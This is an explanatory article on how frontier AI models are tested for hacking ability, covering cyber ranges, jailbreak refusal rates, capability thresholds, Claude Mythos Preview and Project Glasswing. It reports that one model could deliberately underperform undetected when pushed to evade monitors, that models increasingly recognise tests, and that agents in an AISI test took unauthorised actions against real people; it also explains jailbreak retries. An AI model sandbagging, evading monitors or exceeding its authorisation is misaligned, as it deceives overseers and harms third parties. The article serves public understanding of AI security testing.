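# AI and Cyberattacks: Security Testing, Safeguards and Attackers Who Ignore the Rules

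## How attacks, security tests and safeguards work

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system without permission, usually to steal data, extort money, spy or cause damage. For decades, the number of serious attacks depended partly on how many people had the skill to carry one out. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have reduced the skill required. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time, called frontier models, can read large amounts of program code, find flaws in it and write programs that exploit them. Many also work as agents, using tools such as a command line to carry out tasks over many steps with little human help. These abilities are called dual-use because defenders also need them to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. This makes them hard to restrict without restricting defenders too.

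The companies that build frontier models test them for hacking ability and limit what the public versions will do, but criminals and hostile states don't accept such limits.

### The stages of an intrusion

Attackers usually study a company before breaking into its network. They may get in by using a stolen password, sending a deceptive email that persuades an employee to reveal one (phishing), or exploiting a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Their initial access is often limited, perhaps to one laptop with an ordinary employee's rights.

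The attacker therefore tries to gain administrator privileges, which allow them to read every file and switch off security software. They then move through the network from machine to machine, looking for the customer database, the backups or the server that manages everyone's accounts. The victim first notices the attack when the attacker copies the data out, encrypts it and demands money for the key (ransomware), or does both.

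A language model can help at each of these stages, though not equally well. Before the break-in, it can write a convincing phishing email in any language, summarise public information about a target and search code for vulnerabilities. Inside the network, it can interpret an unfamiliar configuration, suggest a next step and repair a failed script. At the end, it can sort thousands of stolen files by value. Criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in real operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report's evidence comes from analyses by AI companies, which mainly see activity on their own services.

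*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes "uplift", where a person runs the attack and the model makes that person faster or more skilled, from "autonomy", where the model runs the whole attack, from the first look at the target to the final theft. Autonomy is much harder to achieve because each step of an intrusion depends on earlier ones, so a defender who blocks one step can stop the rest. It is also more worrying, because one person could use it to run many attacks at once.

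### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability does no harm until someone uses it, and the code or procedure for doing so is called an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. A patch is a changed version of the software that fixes a vulnerability.

Releasing a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, and the maker often publishes a description as well. Until customers install the patch, they are running software with a publicly known flaw. Many organisations take weeks or months to update, sometimes with good reason, since an update can break other programs and a hospital cannot restart its equipment whenever it likes. This delay used to be more tolerable because turning a published fix into a working exploit took a specialist's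 time.

That protection is weakening. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released that September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits from known vulnerabilities. A model can get a perfect score on a public test because its training data included the answers, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed high-severity vulnerabilities in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with much less output. During the test, it also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit. These results come from the configuration for vetted security professionals, which ordinary customers don't get. Even so, organisations that schedule updates by how long a human expert needs to write an exploit are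 probably allowing too much time.

### Two kinds of test that people confuse

A capability test measures whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. Testers reduce or remove the model's protections, give it tools and see how far it gets, to find out what it could do for someone who had got past those protections.

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle in which the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Scores on these rose fast. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. But each puzzle tests only one or a few skills, so a high score is better evidence of uplift than of autonomy. Liu and colleagues found that models available by January 2026 solved easy and medium puzzles quickly, failed the ones that needed long planning,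 and rarely recovered after an error. To test autonomy, the team used 32 environments that were more realistic. Government testers measure autonomy with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks.

Expert-led tests are slower but provide more information. OpenAI had specialists use Astra to attack a well-defended browser and operating system, software that large companies spend heavily to protect. In the browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that needed only a single file to be opened. The chain escaped the sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. These are the first two stages of an intrusion.

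A safeguard test instead measures whether a misuser can get dangerous help from the product. The testers play the misuser and try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap may come from how OpenAI builds such tests. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the fixed jailbreak prompts were written by attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models, so earlier models were bound to do badly on them. The system card's jailbreak tests also target the model alone, without the filters that surround it in the public product.

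A refusal rate also overstates how well a safeguard works, because an attacker can try again. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has an independent 91.5% chance of failing. The chance that every attempt fails is then about 41% for ten attempts (0.915 to the tenth power) and about 7% for thirty. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can close an account long before the thirtieth. But because attackers can retry, OpenAI also runs tests with an attacker that adapts over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts.

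Astra's 100% indicates how dangerous an unprotected copy would be, while its 91.5% indicates how hard it is to use those dangerous capabilities through the official product. Only the first figure would matter to someone who stole the model.

Both kinds of test can make a model look safer than it is. Safeguard tests cover only the tricks that the testers or their attacker models came up with. Capability tests miss abilities that better tools and techniques will bring out later. For that reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. Models may also behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could hide a dangerous ability until after release. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately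 underperform without being detected, but only in tests that pushed it to evade its monitors.

### How a threshold joins the tests

Developers combine the two kinds of test to manage risk. A developer sets a capability threshold in advance by describing an ability that would be dangerous, then tests each new model against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and tests them, restricts the release, or holds the model back. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks of this sort in 2025.

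OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is "Critical", the upper level, if it can use tools to find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems in real use, without human intervention. It is also "Critical" if, told only what to achieve, it can work out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

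This wording comes from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025, and OpenAI still applied it in September 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must protect it against theft and have strong safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. If a model reaches the Critical level, the text calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified which safeguards and security measures would be adequate. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads OpenAI's capability findings and a separate report on the safeguards, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

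Astra was the first model to which OpenAI applied the upper level, Critical. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it paused the internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra did have Critical capability but that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model to the public two days later. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the launch version would do defensive jobs such as reviewing code for security but would not create exploits.

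The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did, but it is less clear that it worked as written. The text calls for a halt. OpenAI paused only part of the work, continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and reached a verdict of "sufficient" twenty-five days after the first warning. That may well have been reasonable. But OpenAI wanted to sell the model, and it had also written the threshold and judged the result. Although it promised to involve government agencies in testing the model's capabilities, its own leadership kept the decision to release.

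OpenAI designed these thresholds around "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A ransomware attack that shuts a hospital group for a month is a disaster for the region, yet it falls far short of that definition. OpenAI's safeguards also cover lesser harms, but a model can be below every threshold and still be very useful to a criminal gang.

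### Safeguards, and what survives when the weights are public

A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training produces. People can use a closed-weight model only through its developer or a licensed host, so every request passes through computers that one of them controls. Nearly all the usual safeguards depend on this control, which developers lose when they release an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify it.

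| Safeguard | How it works on a closed-weight model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Training teaches the model to decline harmful requests | They come with the download, but further training can remove them |
| Classifiers | Separate programs label requests and answers as acceptable or not, and can block them | They work only if the person running the model wants them |
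| Monitoring | The developer looks for patterns of misuse across many conversations | The developer sees nothing |
| Account measures | The developer bans misusers, or applies stricter refusals to risky accounts | There are no accounts |
| Trusted access | Users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked get fewer restrictions | Everyone has full access |
| Rapid response | The developer repairs a newly found jailbreak for all users at once | Nobody can recall or repair the copies |
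| Protection of the weights | Encryption and access controls keep thieves out | There is nothing left to steal |

Developers combine these measures because each one lets some misuse through. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, describes one such combination in an October 2024 plan on its policy page. Fast classifiers check each exchange as it happens, slower ones examine it afterwards in more depth, and what the slower ones catch is used to retrain the fast ones. The design is sensible, but it requires the developer to see the traffic.

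OpenAI warned that Astra's protections would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, and that they would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the internal system that watches its models during training and testing uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

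A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can also leave material about attacks out of the training data. This safeguard should last longer than a trained refusal, because someone who downloads the model would have to teach it the missing skill rather than just remove the refusal. A determined group with enough data and money could still do that.

### Attackers who never agreed to the rules

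Anthropic doubts that one company's restraint is enough. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), makes a weaker commitment. It argues that the overall risk depends on many developers, and that if one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore recommends industry-wide measures that it will not commit to following alone.

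An attacker with an account on a closed-weight service has to get past the safeguards in the table, but one who runs a downloaded model on rented computers faces almost none of them. Laws on frontier AI apply to developers rather than attackers. Restricting access to a model can still give defenders time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can find and fix weaknesses before offensive abilities become widely available. Preparation time is a narrower measure, the number of months between a capability's appearance in a restricted model and its appearance in one without safeguards. How long is that period in practice, do defenders use it, and what can tests, thresholds and safeguards do about attackers who ignore them?

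## A government test: attacking a simulated company network

To measure preparation time, someone has to give the same test to restricted and unrestricted models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, at first by adapting public capture-the-flag challenges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute later built its own cyber ranges because the public challenges were unrealistic, were too simple for advanced models, and had too little of the monitoring that a real attacker has to avoid. The range AISI cites most often is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network.

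### What happens in a run

The network has about 20 computers in four subnets, which are sections that can be isolated from one another. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, experts built vulnerabilities into the network that form a 32-step attack, from initial exploration to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover breaking in.

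During a run, the model enters a command, reads the output and decides what to try next, until it has taken over the network or used up its budget of 100 million tokens. Tokens are fragments of words, and the budget covers those the model reads as well as those it writes. The full record soon becomes too long for the model to process at once, so the testing software replaces older parts with the model's own summary of them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes this method. The testers tell the model when it has completed the whole task, but not whether it is getting closer. A full run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost AISI about $85.

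AISI normally gives each model ten runs, then reports the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reached the end, which can give quite different impressions. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten runs. Those three runs made up 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged only about 18. The number of complete runs better reflects what a company fears, but the average is more useful for comparing weaker models, which never finish.

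### What narrower tests add

The step count doesn't show whether a model stalled halfway through The Last Ones because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. A model can do well on individual tasks and still fail to put them in order or recover from its own mistakes, according to *CyScenarioBench*, which describes a test built by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks.

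AISI also has a suite of 96 narrow tasks, each of which tests one or a few skills in a self-contained setting. Examples are working out what a program does without its source code, attacking a website and breaking weak encryption. For comparisons over time AISI uses 70 of them, at four levels of difficulty:

- 18 "technical non-expert" tasks, for someone like a data analyst who knows computers but little about security
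- 25 "apprentice" tasks, for someone with roughly one to three years' experience in security
- 19 "practitioner" tasks, for someone with three to ten years
- 8 "expert" tasks, for someone with more than ten years

A model gets five attempts at each of the seventy tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Using many tasks gives a finer measure than using one network, and can show, for example, that a model is good at attacking websites and bad at cryptography. However, the tasks don't test whether the model could combine those skills over a day's work.

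Neither test measures how well a model does against software that large companies have spent years protecting. Lee and Brumley (2026) designed *ExploitBench*, the public test on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%, to measure this. It uses 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine, with all of the engine's usual defences switched on. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of these vulnerabilities.

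Making a program crash is far easier than taking control of it, yet most earlier tests of this kind counted a crash as success. Lee and Brumley instead divided the work into 16 achievements in five tiers. From lowest to highest, the tiers are reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, gaining limited control inside the engine, extending that control beyond the engine's protective boundary, and running code of the model's choosing. A grading program checks each achievement, for instance by hiding a fresh random number that only a working exploit could read, so output that merely reports success doesn't pass. Each model gets three runs per flaw, each with up to 300 rounds of reasoning and action, and the best result counts.

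The model also receives the patch that fixed the flaw, so ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn a published fix into an attack. It doesn't measure whether the model could have found the flaw, or what it would do in a company network afterwards.

### Results from 2025 to July 2026

Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged about 11 steps, roughly matching the later result of an open-weight model. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16.

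Two large jumps followed in one month. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the three complete runs described above, the first by any model, and a 73% success rate on expert-level narrow tasks. The second jump came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs and did slightly better than Mythos Preview on the expert tasks, by 71.4% to 68.6%. AISI later gave GPT-5.5's result on the range as three of ten. Because two companies reached the same level almost together, the jump is unlikely to have come from a peculiarity of one model.

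ExploitBench shows the same jump more starkly. Lee and Brumley compared Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, with eight publicly available models. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. None of the public models did this under the standard conditions, although GPT-5.5 did it once when using OpenAI's own coding tool. The public models mostly only triggered the flaw, though some gained limited control within the engine.

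In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six runs out of ten. It also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three runs out of ten. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower, getting stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before it reached the industrial equipment. A model can evidently improve a good deal between versions that share a name.

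By July, complete runs were no longer rare. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly assessed an open-weight model and included figures for its closed-weight rivals. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed-weight models had completed The Last Ones, and that the two most capable did so in six and seven runs out of ten. The leading American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps, so the range was becoming less able to distinguish between them.

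### How fast the ability is growing

AISI measures the length of its narrow tasks by how long they take human experts. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates each model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. To estimate a growth rate, AISI tracks the best models over time and calculates how long the horizon takes to double.

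In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At that rate the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold under the earlier estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the newer trend. In May, AISI said it could not tell whether their results were a single leap or the start of an even faster trend.

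The narrow tasks probably can't settle that question. Only six of them take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The figure of 4.7 months is therefore best read as AISI's estimate of the pace before April 2026, and the pace has likely been faster since.

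Other groups have found similar rates with different tasks. Horizons on general software tasks have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, according to AISI's calculation from data by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested its tasks with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The rate depends on which tasks and models a group includes, but all of these estimates are well under a year.

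### How much ten runs can show

Ten runs are few, and chance affects the result. Suppose a model completes The Last Ones in seven runs out of ten. Its true success rate, the share it would complete over thousands of runs, could be well above or below 70%. A standard way to calculate the plausible range is the 95% Wilson interval. It contains every true rate *p* for which a result of 0.7 would lie within 1.96 standard errors:

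|0.7 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10)

Solving for *p* gives 0.645 ± 0.248, or about 40% to 89%. For six out of ten, the range is about 31% to 83%. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so the July results are no real evidence that the model with seven completions was better than the one with six. Even the range for three out of ten, 11% to 60%, overlaps with both. The average number of steps helps in comparing the models because every run adds to it, including those that fail.

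The interval covers only chance variation in the results on this network, so it doesn't show how the model would do on a different one. CAISI tries to reduce that problem by combining many tasks from several tests into a single score. The method borrows from Item Response Theory, which examiners use to estimate together how hard questions are and how able students are. Completing a hard task therefore counts for more than completing an easy one.

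On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of completing a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model with a 50% chance of success has odds of 1. A model that scores 400 points higher has odds of 10, which is a success rate of 10/11, or about 91%. On a harder task that the first model completes only 5% of the time, the odds rise from 1/19 to 10/19, which is a success rate of about 34%. For an attacker who can try repeatedly, the rise from 5% to 34% may matter more than the rise from 50% to 91%.

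### Why testers switch the safeguards off

AISI and CAISI ran closed-weight models with system-level safeguards disabled, as is usual in a capability test. With filters on, a run that ended in a blocked request would score badly regardless of the model's ability. The unfiltered score is also the relevant one for preparation time.

Testing like this has its own dangers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test with open internet access and disabled filters, in which agents in 10 of 122 runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute resumed most of its work about two months later, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor runs in real time.

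### Why a score can be too low

Even with the safeguards off, testers may not see everything a model can do, most obviously if they give it too few tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, gave models far more tokens than published tests usually allow and found large gains on several tests, including those for cybersecurity. Newer models generally scored higher at large token limits because they could use the extra tokens to solve harder tasks. A test with a small fixed limit can therefore make progress look slower than it is. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

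McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results as a curve against the number of tokens used. The high end of the token range indicates what a well-funded state could achieve, and the low end indicates what an ordinary criminal could afford. This seems clearly better than reporting a single number, although it costs much more to produce.

The software around the model also affects the results. Lee and Brumley repeated ExploitBench with automatic reminders that told a model to submit its work or to keep going. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained limited control of the engine on 22 flaws instead of 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 flaws to 8, partly because technical failures ended more of its runs early. Mythos Preview also did slightly worse at the top tier, with 16 flaws instead of 18. No single set-up works best for every model, and attackers have more time to find the right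 one than testers who have to meet a publication date.

### Why a score can mislead in the other direction

The Last Ones is easier than a real company network in several ways. It has no defensive software and nobody is watching it, so a model can set off alarms at every step without consequence. In a real company, one alarm might lead someone to disconnect the machine. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests should include active defenders. The designers also built a route through the network, so a model that keeps searching will eventually find it, whereas a real attacker may spend days on a network that has no way in.

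The lack of any penalty for alarms is probably the most serious of these gaps, because avoiding detection seems to be a separate skill. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on individual network attack challenges, up from 94% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. A range that ignores alarms would show the first two improvements but not that evasion had hardly changed.

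### A harder range with no planted route

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the best models, and it has since built several harder ones. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. This range has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a route through it. The models were told to win administrative control of the research part of the network and received no other guidance.

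GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Chance can't plausibly explain this difference, because the Wilson interval for 12 out of 12 starts at about 76%. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, did not complete AISI's hardest range either.

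*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

The objection about the planted route does not apply to Zero Energy, and the objection about defences applies only in part, because its machines ran automatic protection software. But it had no security staff and no AI system to respond to an attack. AISI also had to turn off one group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the network's set-up made the attack easier still by letting the models reach protected internal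 services without first breaking into the outer machines. The result is strong evidence that these models can find their own way through a fairly well-secured network, though it is harder to judge how much the mistake helped them.

The network also differed from a real company's in ways that could have made it easier or harder to attack. It was small and newly built, and it had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on. It had no real employees or forgotten old systems, both of which often make an attacker's work easier.

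### What a score can decide

A complete run of The Last Ones is good evidence about one kind of target. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had been given network access. Many real organisations have systems like this, so a government can reasonably act on the result without knowing how the model would do against a better-defended target such as a bank. AISI used the result to urge organisations to install updates, control access and keep proper logs. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the range's security design, told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

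Such a score can support a developer's decision about safeguards. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" on its own scale and Astra "Critical", and Zero Energy also clearly distinguished the two models. But AISI published that result almost three months after Astra's release, so it could only support a decision OpenAI had already made. And because the safeguards were off, the score can't help a developer judge whether they are strong enough for release.

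A score of this kind also cannot predict how many attacks will follow, because that depends on who can get the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy, although a skilled person working with a model may well achieve more than the model alone.

Low scores deserve more caution than high ones. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in AISI's April report, but by May it was clear that this failure did not mark a limit on the model.

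## Claude Mythos Preview: a model held back because of its test results

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable frontier model to date. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the 244-page card was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

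*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in large part because of its skill at building exploits. Earlier Claude models could find vulnerabilities but rarely managed to exploit them.

### What Anthropic tested

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the change in two ways. In one test, models tried to write exploits for flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed these flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

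The other test used about a thousand open-source projects. The models tried to crash the programs at roughly 7,000 points, and the team graded each crash from 1 (minor) to 5 (full control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 caused about 250 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5, all ten in fully patched software.

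Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, any developer that builds a much better programming model will probably also build a much better hacking model, even if it doesn't intend to.

To rule out answers remembered from training data, the team also had Mythos Preview look for zero-days. The team put a program and its source code on an isolated system without internet access and told the model to look for a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model ranked most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then reviewed each report and filtered out the trivial ones.

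Within weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws that it rated as serious, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an outsider crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed the flaw.

Anthropic ran the search on OpenBSD a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and got several dozen other findings from it. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the more realistic price is $20,000, which a criminal group or a state could afford.

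Some of the other well-known findings were less dangerous. The model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. The model also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart on a shared server, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

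Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests the model could help amateurs as well as experts.

### How Anthropic checked the findings

A language model can write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, partly because a standard tool can confirm such errors automatically. A person has to judge how serious an error is. Expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and a rating within one level of the model's in 98%.

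A larger check was less flattering. The May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all of them from six outside security firms, found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but that only 1,094 (62.4%) were of high or critical severity. The model had therefore overrated about 31% of the real flaws:

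(1,587 − 1,094) / 1,587 ≈ 0.31

The two checks differ partly because the second covered only flaws that the model had already rated as serious, so reviewers could only correct the ratings downwards. By then the model had rated 6,202 open-source flaws high or critical. Applying the confirmed share of 62.4% gives about 3,870, which is a better estimate of how many were serious if the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones.

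Outsiders could verify very little in April, because more than 99% of the flaws had no patch and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic published hashes instead. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and any change to the document changes the code. When Anthropic later publishes a report, anyone can confirm that the company had already written it when it published the hash. A match doesn't show that the finding is important.

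### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing began with eleven partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

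The partners were to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, test their defences and share what they learned with one another. Users accept monitoring in return for access to Mythos models. Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

By May 22, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

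On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the expanded programme reached only a tiny share of them.

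### Why fixing lags behind finding

Anthropic separately scans open-source projects itself, and the public figures are most detailed for this work. The model first identifies a candidate flaw. One of the six security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code. Anthropic also sends some reports to maintainers without this check, in some cases at their request. The maintainers then write and release a patch. By convention, the details stay private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

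Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, most recently on November 2. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the number of reports and patches in May.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

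The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 650 new flaws a month, while maintainers patched about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

Anthropic's count probably misses some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly to maintainers and may include false alarms. Anthropic also changed how it counts reports. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total fell between October and November because the company removed duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn.

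In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that many patches were late only because the 90-day period had just begun, but that explains much less of the November backlog. The more lasting cause is that people have to do most of the work after the model finds a flaw. The security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic calls this review the step that limits the pace. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

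Companies that fix their own code can move much faster because they don't need an overworked outside maintainer to accept the fix. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, its users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with a publicly available model.

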